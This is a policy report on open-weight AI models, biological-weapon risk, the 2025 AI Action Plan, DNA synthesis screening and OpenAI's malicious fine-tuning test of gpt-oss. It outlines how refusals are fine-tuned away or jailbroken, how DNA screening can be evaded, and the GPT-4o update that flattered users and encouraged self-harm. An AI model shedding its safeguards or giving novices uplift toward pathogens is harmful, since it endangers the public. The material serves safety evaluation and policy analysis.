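# Open-weight AI and biological misuse in 2025 US policy

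## What an open-weight release is and why biology is a special worry

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models this way, and OpenAI did the same in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. Two weeks earlier, the White House had endorsed open-weight models in its AI Action Plan, which also warned that AI could help people make biological weapons. A government can hold both positions, but it then needs a way to decide which models, if any, are too dangerous to publish.

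### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model is a very large calculation that turns text into numbers, passes them through layers of simple connected units, and predicts what text should follow. The strengths of the connections are called weights. Training starts with arbitrary weights, which produce useless output. The training software feeds the model an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. The developer then has the trained weights as a file of numbers. For a leading model, training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the whole effort costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the research.

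Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as a collection of medical scans. Developers also fine-tune by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods start from weights that someone else has already paid to train. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, noted in its July 2024 report on open models that customising a model typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch. It added that the gap will probably widen.

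In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes a model by rewarding it for declining harmful requests. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes, and also filtered some hazardous biology out of the text the model first learned from. Filtering tries to keep the knowledge out of the weights, while refusal training leaves it there and changes how the model responds when someone asks for it. For this reason *The Open-Weight Problem*, The Counterfactual's explainer for people in biosecurity policy, calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic". Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with more fine-tuning.

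### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of most levels of access that developers allow to their models. Google kept its Flamingo model to itself. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic let customers' software send requests to Claude 4 through an API, a programming interface to a model that stays on the company's servers. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through an API. All of these are closed models, because the weights never leave the company's control. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. BigScience, a research collaboration, also published the training data and code for its model BLOOM, under a licence with some restrictions on use. A fully open-source release includes the same materials without such restrictions.

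News reports often loosely call Llama and DeepSeek's models "open source", though their developers withheld the training data and training code. The missing data and code matter a lot to researchers who want to reproduce a model, but much less for misuse, because a person with the weights alone can run the model and retrain it.

### What the developer gives up

If a company discovers after launch that its closed model gives useful answers to questions it should have refused, it can search its logs to see who asked them and what answers they got, then suspend those accounts. It can also add a filter or retrain the model, and every user gets the corrected version at once, whether they want it or not. If that isn't enough, it can switch the model off. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update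 flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, set that episode beside gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI has no equivalent move there. All four powers go when the weights are out:

- **Monitoring.** The model runs on the user's own machine or on rented servers, and no record of the conversation reaches the developer.
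- **Blocking accounts.** There are no accounts. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer has no view of who is breaking it. A filter that ships alongside the model is one that the user can delete.
- **Patching.** The developer can publish a corrected version, and careful users will probably switch to it. Someone who wants the fault will keep the old copy.
- **Withdrawal.** Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which does hinder casual users. Copies on private drives stay where they are. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to take it down from.

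Some obstacles to misuse remain after a model's weights are released. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so NTIA expects legal takedown requests to have more effect on them than on small ones, and a cloud company that hosts an open model may monitor its customers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues for a similar reason that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced actors. But these obstacles depend on people other than the developer, and they weaken as hardware gets cheaper.

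Closed models are not fully secure either. Users get past their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and thieves could in principle steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. So the choice is between imperfect control and almost none. A company that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has released.

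### Why people want open weights anyway

In Washington, the argument for open weights is largely about avoiding dependence on a model's owner. A company that builds its product on a closed model must accept the owner's prices and terms, and the owner can retire the model. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that the Trump administration backs open-weight models because they give startups dependable, cheaper alternatives to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Cost also explains much of the appeal of Chinese models to American firms. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen to power its customer service agent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and treats government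 restriction of open models as a greater danger than the models themselves.

Privacy is another reason to release weights. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines never has to send patient or customer records to a developer. Open weights also help researchers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, often requires the weights, which an API does not provide. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the hazards of open weights, credit DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about its model, and people who speak languages with few commercial customers can adapt a model to their language.

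Nobody really knows the economic value of open-weight models. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a European think tank's case for tiered release, found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and relied on estimates for open-source software and open science instead. Open-weight models are cheaper to use, but Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that organisations running them may have to supply the safety and security controls that a provider would otherwise handle, as reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The most vocal advocates on each side also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when many firms run their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from access to closed ones.

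### From information to an attack

None of this is specific to biology, since an open model can also help with fraud or hacking without the developer seeing it. Biology differs partly in the size of its worst case, because a disease spreads by itself after the first release. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the US policy research organisation RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra compares COVID-19, with about 7 million confirmed deaths, to the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in under two years. A society can watch the harm from hacking or fraud grow and adjust, but the first clear evidence that a model was too capable in biology might be an engineered pandemic.

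Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what they could do without it. Guerra describes bioweapons uplift as the lowering of technical, operational or motivational barriers. OpenAI uses the idea in its internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High capability" in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise.

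Besides getting information, an attacker has to acquire materials, make the agent, test that it works, and release it so that it reaches people, and can fail at any of these steps. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public, but laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally learn at the bench and that written instructions leave out. A model might supply some of that by answering questions as they come up. It can't do the physical work or provide materials, and later steps are subject to other controls, such as nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are.

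How much a model helps an attacker depends on where in the chain the help comes. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of the four stages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through all of them (the figures are invented, and real stages are not independent). A model that raises the chance at one stage to five in ten raises the overall chance to 5 in 10,000, while a model that doubles the chance at every stage raises it to 16 in 10,000. Modest help at every stage can therefore matter more than expert help at one. But if the chance at any stage stays near zero, the overall chance does too, however much the model helps with the others. Much of the disagreement about AI and bioweapons is about which of these cases is closer to reality.

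Weapons treaties and national security law prevent researchers from directly testing how much AI models help people make biological weapons. Researchers instead measure help on harmless stand-in tasks and debate how well the results carry over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. Excluding biology in general from models' knowledge wouldn't solve the problem, because the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also helps people develop vaccines and diagnostics.

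### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk its release adds to what existing models and other sources already pose. Marginal risk is easy to confuse with uplift, which compares a person who has the model with the same person without it. A model can give a novice a lot of uplift and still carry almost no marginal risk if an equally capable model has been free to download for months.

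In 2024, NTIA assessed open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open models that people can already download. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus on judging openness this way. The reasoning is that if many people already have a comparable model, withholding a new one gives up its benefits without protecting anyone.

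Small increases in risk add up over successive releases. If, to use invented numbers again, the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 0.2% a year and each of ten successive open models adds 0.1 percentage points, the chance rises to 1.2% a year.

| | Added by this release | Yearly risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before any release | – | 0.2% |
| 1st release | 0.1 points | 0.3% |
| 4th release | 0.1 points | 0.6% |
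| 10th release | 0.1 points | 1.2% |

Suppose the yearly risk of a biological attack starts at 0.2%, and ten open-weight releases each add 0.1 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully report a small addition, and a test of marginal risk alone that allows the first release will allow all ten. Together, the releases multiply the yearly risk by six and raise the chance of at least one such attack in a decade from about 2% to about 11%. Relative comparisons make the later releases look even safer, since the first raises the existing risk by half and the tenth by only one-eleventh. A 0.5% ceiling on total yearly risk would rule out the fourth release.

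OpenAI's researchers and their critics draw opposite conclusions from the fact that an open release can't be reversed. Wallace and colleagues write that because a developer can do so little after an open release, they gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to the change relative to existing technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that, for the same reason, releases should not depend on comparison with earlier open models, and calls that practice a "slippery slope". The arithmetic seems to favor the second position, at least where no one is tracking the total risk. NTIA also cautioned that the presence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. But a ceiling on absolute risk requires someone to estimate the total, and real estimates are far less precise than the figures in the table.

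### Chronology, 2025–2026

- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model comparable to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **5 August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss and publishes *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its test of how dangerous others could make it.
- **5 August 2026:** Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the government's voluntary review of advanced models will leave open ones out.
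- **18 August 2026:** RAND publishes a biosecurity strategy for the AI era with nine layers of defence.
- **November 2026:** Concordia AI and Z.AI publish their framework for open-weight models and note that no one has yet articulated risk thresholds specific to them.
- **By 21 November 2026:** The government issues new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* story listed by Homeland Security News Wire.
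- **24 November 2026:** A White House official tells Reuters that the administration's policy has been "strong support" for open-weight models.

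## What the AI Action Plan says about open models and about biological weapons

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) makes the case for open models on pages 4 and 5 of its 23 pages of text, in a chapter on innovation, and warns about biological weapons on pages 22 and 23, in a chapter on diplomacy and security. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who advised President Trump on science, AI and national security, signed the introduction, which calls the contents policy recommendations for the federal government. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025) described them to clients as nonbinding goals. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the document as applying mainly to the government and not to private companies. The president can use such a plan to direct his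 agencies, but developers are not legally required to follow it.

### The endorsement of open models

The White House treats open-source and open-weight models together and first gives three familiar reasons for supporting them: start-ups can avoid depending on the owner of a closed model, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data away from vendors, and academics get the weights and training data that rigorous experiments often need. The third reason only partly applies to open-weight models, which usually come without their training data.

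The remaining reasons concern America's position in the world. Open models could become global standards in parts of business and academic research, so the White House says they have "geostrategic value" and wants leading ones to be "founded on American values". The Plan doesn't define those values, but its preceding section, on free speech, indicates what the White House means. In that section, the White House wants agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". It also asks CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Both sections focus on a model's politics, and neither mentions the harm someone might do with a model's help.

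The White House writes that the choice between open and closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. This reassures closed developers as well as open ones, because it means the White House does not intend to make a company like Anthropic publish its weights. The Plan contains no exceptions, though the word "fundamentally" might leave room for them.

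Five recommended actions follow:

1. NIST (the Commerce Department's standards agency), the White House science office OSTP and the National Science Foundation should work with industry on a financial market for computing power. Start-ups and academics could then buy what they need without signing long contracts with the largest cloud companies.
2. The government should partner with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software, through a pilot programme called the National AI Research Resource.
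3. It should lay the foundations for a lasting version of that programme.
4. OSTP should lead a new national strategic plan for AI research and development.
5. NTIA should bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

Only the NTIA action mentions open models. The other four would help anyone who lacks enough computing power or research support, including laboratories that never publish a model. None of the five actions calls for developers to test anything before release.

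### Where the endorsement came from

The White House doesn't explain in the Plan why it took up open models, so its reasons have to be inferred partly from timing. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Trump publicly called it a wake-up call for American industry. His order commissioning the Plan is dated 23 January, so R1 probably didn't prompt the Plan as a whole. The passage on open models looks much more like a response to R1, although iteschews any mention of DeepSeek, as does the rest of the Plan. In it, the White House writes that the country needs "to ensure" it has leading open models, which an administration confident that American companies already led would be unlikely to write.

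At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance said that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology, and the White House quotes him in the Plan's introduction. He was talking about regulation in general, but the argument easily extends to open models. A testing requirement costs a start-up more, relative to its size, than it costs Google, and a ban on publishing weights would leave everyone buying from a few closed providers. The Plan's point about start-ups is based on the same concern.

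Developers and investors had already made that case. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued publicly since 2023 against limits on open models, largely on grounds of competition. OpenAI's comment on the Plan, in March 2025, cited DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. It is hard to know how much any of them influenced the drafting. Business liked the Plan. In a reaction reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, praises it for removing roadblocks and concentrating on AI's benefits.

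The Plan's endorsement of open models was also closer to the Biden administration's position than its tone suggests. NTIA's July 2024 report had already recommended against restricting open weights, based on the evidence then available. It also recommended that the government keep collecting evidence on the risks of open models and be ready to act on it. The Plan does not include a similar recommendation.

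Biosecurity groups asked instead for work on AI safety and nucleic acid synthesis screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wanted the government's AI safety institute, which later became CAISI, to develop methods for testing models for biosecurity vulnerabilities. It also asked the administration to keep the existing federal framework for synthesis screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, urged the government in its *Public Comment Response to RFI* to lead internationally on both AI safety and screening. Versions of these requests appear in the Plan's last two pages. The Plan's passages on open models and on biological weapons seem to respond to different groups, which may be why nobody connected them.

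### The passages on weapons

On page 22, the White House warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including in cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. It reasons that because American companies lead in AI, the risks in their frontier models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". This assumes that adversaries will get similar models only after some delay. The assumption is reasonable for closed models, but adversaries can download an open-weight American model on the day it is released.

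The White House recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that have expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks. It also recommends that CAISI look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers and keep their tests up to date.

The Plan does not require developers to hand over their models, so the partnership depends on companies agreeing to take part. It does not specify whether testing comes before or after release, or what result would count as a failure. It also does not define "frontier". This matters for open models, which have usually trailed the best closed ones, because a model well behind the frontier can still be good enough to help a novice.

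On page 23, the White House writes that AI could bring cures for new diseases but could also give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. It proposes a layered system for screening out malicious actors, which it calls "the solution to this problem". Every institution that receives federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from suppliers that check both orders and customers. The White House wants this rule to be enforced, so that compliance doesn't rest on suppliers' or buyers' word. It also wants OSTP to convene government and industry to design a way for synthesis companies to share data about suspicious customers, so that someone whom one company turns away can't go to the next.

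The remaining biosecurity action repeats, word for word, the item on page 22 about building national security tests for AI models. So the White House saw model testing as part of biosecurity. But it proposed mandatory rules only for buying DNA, and those rules would apply to scientists and their institutions.

| Part of the Plan | Who acts | What they should do | What a model developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
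| Open models, pp. 4–5 | NIST, OSTP, National Science Foundation, NTIA | Widen access to computing, plan research, promote adoption | Nothing |
| Protection of AI innovations, p. 12 | Defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, CAISI | Help developers guard against hackers and insiders | Nothing; cooperation is voluntary |
| Frontier model risks, p. 22 | CAISI and expert agencies | Test models for CBRNE and cyber risks | Nothing; cooperation is voluntary |
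| DNA purchases, p. 23 | Federally funded research institutions | Buy only from suppliers that screen | Nothing |
| Customer data, p. 23 | OSTP, other agencies, industry | Design a way to share data on suspicious buyers | Nothing |

### Looking for a link between the two

The Plan never connects the open release of models to biological risk. It doesn't use the terms "open-source" or "open-weight" after page 5 or mention biological weapons before page 22. Several of the pages in between would have been natural places to connect the two.

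In the section on interpretability, control and robustness (pages 9 and 10), the White House asks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on these problems, mainly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. Robustness research could include ways to stop people fine-tuning away a model's refusals, which would be directly relevant to open weights, but the Plan does not mention this. The evaluation section on page 10 covers measuring whether AI systems work reliably, and helping agencies test systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. The pages on AI for science do not discuss misuse either, though they propose automated biology laboratories that researchers could use remotely and a genome-sequencing programme whose data could help train biological AI models.

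The Plan comes closest to supporting limits on publishing weights on page 12, where the White House says that government and industry must together weigh the "dissemination of cutting-edge AI technologies" against national security. Read alone, that sentence could justify such limits. But the only action listed beneath it asks the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, together with CAISI, to help developers protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and similar threats. The government should therefore help a company prevent the theft of its weights, while the company remains free to publish them. These positions are compatible if companies keep their most dangerous models closed, a decision the Plan leaves to them.

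The Plan's pages on export controls deal with chips and chipmaking equipment. The White House also calls for strong controls on "sensitive technologies" in general, but doesn't list model weights among them. The introduction includes a broad commitment to prevent the misuse of advanced technology and to watch for unforeseen risks. An official who wanted to restrict an open release could cite that commitment, but the Plan contains no procedure for restricting one.

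### An imagined model

Suppose a small American company with no federal contracts has trained a language model and plans to publish the weights on Friday. It asked a group of people without laboratory training to use the model to plan and troubleshoot a harmless procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. They did far better than a similar group with only a search engine. The staff conclude that the model would give novices real help in making a known pathogen.

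The company ran this test voluntarily; the Plan does not require any testing. CAISI and its partner agencies could have run better tests, perhaps using classified knowledge of what makes a weapon work, but only if the company gave them access before release. Otherwise, CAISI has to wait for the public release on Friday to download the model.

The Plan contains no duty to report the result to CAISI, to the companies that sell DNA or to the public. On page 18, the White House calls for better sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities, but it asks federal agencies to share what they know with the private sector. The company might well tell CAISI anyway, as most people who had seen that result probably would.

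Only the company can stop the release. Officials could ask it to wait, and their request would have some influence on a start-up that hopes for federal business. A power to forbid publication would have to come from some other law. The AI Action Plan leaves the decision "fundamentally up to the developer," which suggests that officials have little interest in finding such a law.

By Saturday thousands of people have the file. CAISI can test it and warn other agencies about what it can do, but no agency can get it back. The only safeguard in the Plan that still works is the DNA synthesis screening on page 23. Someone who wants to turn the model's advice into a pathogen may need synthetic DNA, and a supplier that screens will check the sequence and the customer regardless of which model gave the advice or whether the company tested it honestly. This safeguard is weaker against the novice in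 this example, who works at home, because the Plan's purchase rule covers institutions with federal research money.

### Was a release rule necessary?

The example suggests that the White House left a gap. It encouraged open releases, which no one can reverse, acknowledged that powerful models might help people make weapons, and arranged for tests, but it did not say what should happen when an open model does badly on one. A company still decides whether to release the model, although it has commercial reasons to do so and most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

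Defenders of the Plan answer that a rule about models would have been the wrong tool. An American release rule would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and a determined attacker would download a Chinese model instead. Screening DNA orders works against someone who used a Chinese model, a stolen one, a closed model with its refusals defeated, or a textbook. *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, makes a large part of this argument. China's AI industry relies more on open models, which makes safeguards inside the model harder to impose, but an attacker still has to turn a design into physical material. ChinaTalk adds that screening places very little burden on AI developers, since most of it falls on DNA suppliers. On this view, the government could keep all the benefits of open models and put its controls where they would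 do the most good.

The wording on page 23 supports the defence, since the White House calls screening "the solution". Screening also has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter asking for legislation to require it. AI executives have an obvious reason to favour a rule whose costs fall on another industry, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the version in a biotechnology trade publication, includes former White House officials among the signatories. However, people can support mandatory screening without thinking that it makes a release rule unnecessary, and the fact that the signatories were still asking Congress for it suggests that the Plan had not yet delivered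 it.

In the earlier invented example of a four-stage attack, a model that doubled the chance of success at every stage raised the overall chance from 1 to 16 in 10,000. If screening then blocks nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise get through the acquisition stage, the overall chance falls to 1.6 in 10,000, not far above the original. If screening blocks only half, it falls to 8 in 10,000, eight times the original. The defence of the Plan therefore depends on screening that stops nearly everyone, and on the attacker having to go through a DNA supplier.

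### How far screening was in force by late 2026

Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that gene synthesis could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had written screening software for gene synthesis companies.

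In April 2024, the federal government made life sciences funding conditional on buying from suppliers that followed OSTP's framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the US health department's preparedness office. The duties of suppliers to federally funded researchers began on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Trump signed an order on biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

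In July 2025, when the White House called screening the solution, its agencies were supposed to be rewriting the only federal framework for it. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. That puts the deadline in August 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss.

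What applied in the meantime is unclear. According to ChinaTalk, the administration had dropped the 2024 framework. But *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) described a federal screening standard that was still due to change on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, the government had not issued the promised guidance, so suppliers would have had trouble working out what the standard required.

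On paper, the November policy improves on the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. According to NTI, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Under new rules, benchtop synthesisers must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and its eligibility for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

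Most of this had not yet happened at the end of 2026. The government is phasing in the policy over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news account of reporting in *Science*. NTI expects the policy to take full effect in October 2027. NIST is responsible for writing standards and testing screeners, "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer quoted by 王, welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST has the money to do so much so quickly.

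Even if fully implemented, the policy won't cover a novice working at home, because it binds only people and organisations that take federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from any supplier. A supplier with both federal and private customers may decide to screen everyone, and ChinaTalk notes that many of the major companies already screen voluntarily, so private orders are often screened too. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI points out that the government acknowledges in the policy's preamble that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards.

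Buyers can also get around a supplier's check. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who thinks the policy will make misuse harder, told *Science* that someone could split an order into pieces below the 50-letter threshold and spread them across several suppliers, 王 reports. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected more broadly that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. She also noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply to new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to offer buy-backs or trade-ins for machines already in use, but doesn't require it. American policy also applies only within the United States, and about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that requirements for selling to American customers could spread screening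 abroad without a treaty, although a rule limited to federally funded buyers gives foreign companies a weaker incentive than a rule for the whole market would.

A supplier's legal duty to screen is the same whatever model the attacker used, but the screening software can fail against better models. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 paper in *Science* that found some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past suppliers' software in computer-based tests. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies shipped fixes before publication. That is fairly encouraging, but effective screening still depends on defenders finding each weakness first and every supplier installing the update.

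Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) welcome the new policy in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has its own DNA security programme and so has reason to promote screening. But they say that screening gene-length orders is insufficient as a standalone safeguard because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces, and that AI agents may leave many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches. Their targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep it hard for outsiders to tell which suppliers might let an order through, because a determined buyer would look for them.

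In late 2026, the defence of the Plan therefore rested on gene synthesis screening, which was voluntary for most buyers and not yet fully in force for the others. Screening was already worth having, and it may become a strong barrier to unskilled attackers. It could not justify going without a release rule in July 2025, because that summer's open models came out more than two years before even the limited screening requirement was due to take full effect. The defence would be considerably stronger if Congress made screening universal. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. On 12 November 2026, NTI was still urging Congress to merge the Senate and House bills on screening and pass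 the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

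## OpenAI's worst-case biological test of gpt-oss

The AI Action Plan let developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. Before publishing gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, OpenAI trained a private copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as capable as possible in the parts of biology relevant to making a weapon. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). It wanted to estimate how dangerous a skilled and hostile person could make the model.

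### Why tests of the released model were not enough

Developers of open models had mostly tested the version they were about to publish by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals, as Wallace and colleagues note Google did for Gemma and Meta did for Llama. Counting refusals is sensible for a closed model, because users can only reach the version that refuses. Once the weights are public, an attacker will probably use a modified version that the test didn't cover.

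OpenAI also ran ordinary tests and reported the results in the safety document for the release, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In these tests, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answers to a standard set of requests for help with violent crime. It resisted known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, about as well as the closed model o4-mini. OpenAI also found that the unmodified model did not reach the company's thresholds for High capability in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement.

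A model's refusals are weak evidence that an open release is safe, because users can train them away. On one set of detailed questions about biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing, without teaching it any new biology, it scored 62.5%. In the model card, OpenAI repeats its earlier view that tests of open models should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

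### What High capability means

High capability in biology means giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. A model that only repeats what is in a textbook therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does one that is useful only to trained virologists. The word "known" limits the definition to threats that already exist.

OpenAI's staff run tests that stand in for the steps where they expect a novice to get stuck, and compare the model's scores with those of human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, then reviews the results and judges whether the model is High, rather than relying on any single score.

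OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have adequate safeguards for models it rates High in capability, and almost none of the safeguards it uses for closed models would still work once the weights were published. A High rating would therefore have made it very hard to release gpt-oss under the framework.

### The assumed attacker

The attacker in OpenAI's scenario knows how to train AI models, can collect specialised data, and has a seven-figure computing budget. OpenAI assumes that this attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could would gain little from the release.

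The price of the training run alone doesn't explain that assumption. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is within a seven-figure budget. The attacker presumably lacks the other things needed, such as the data, experienced engineers and money for failed attempts. OpenAI's release provides the results of all that work for free.

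A skilled attacker matters even though High capability is about novices, because the person who fine-tunes the model and the person who uses it can be different people. One competent engineer could remove the refusals, improve the model's biology capabilities and pass the file to any number of novices, who would need only the hardware to run it. The larger model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on as little as 16 gigabytes. Hardware is therefore a low barrier to misusing these models, unlike the very largest open models.

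### How OpenAI trained the dangerous copy

OpenAI began by rewarding a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, to imitate what any attacker would do first. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, held steady. OpenAI had used the same method to make "helpful-only" versions of its closed models for internal testing.

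OpenAI then trained the model in biology by reinforcement learning. The model learned to search the web while reasoning, and it practised on public biology questions, material from experts and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI gave extra attention to finding mistakes because the model trailed human experts most at that skill in early experiments. Wallace and colleagues describe the training only in outline to avoid helping attackers repeat it, and OpenAI has kept the tuned copies private.

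A model with a web browser can cheat on a test by looking up the answers. On tests where this was a risk, OpenAI blocked websites likely to contain the answers, used software to check the browsing records for cheating, and had people review whatever the software flagged.

### The comparison models

To judge whether the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss had reached High capability, OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model that the company had already placed below that level. If gpt-oss couldn't outdo o3 even after this tuning, it was probably below High as well. OpenAI tested a version of o3 with its refusals removed and browsing switched on, so the comparison also gives an idea of what a user might get from a closed model by defeating its safeguards.

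To judge how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download, OpenAI compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had planned to compare it mainly with DeepSeek's model, and added the other two when they came out during the work.

### Four internal tests and their human baselines

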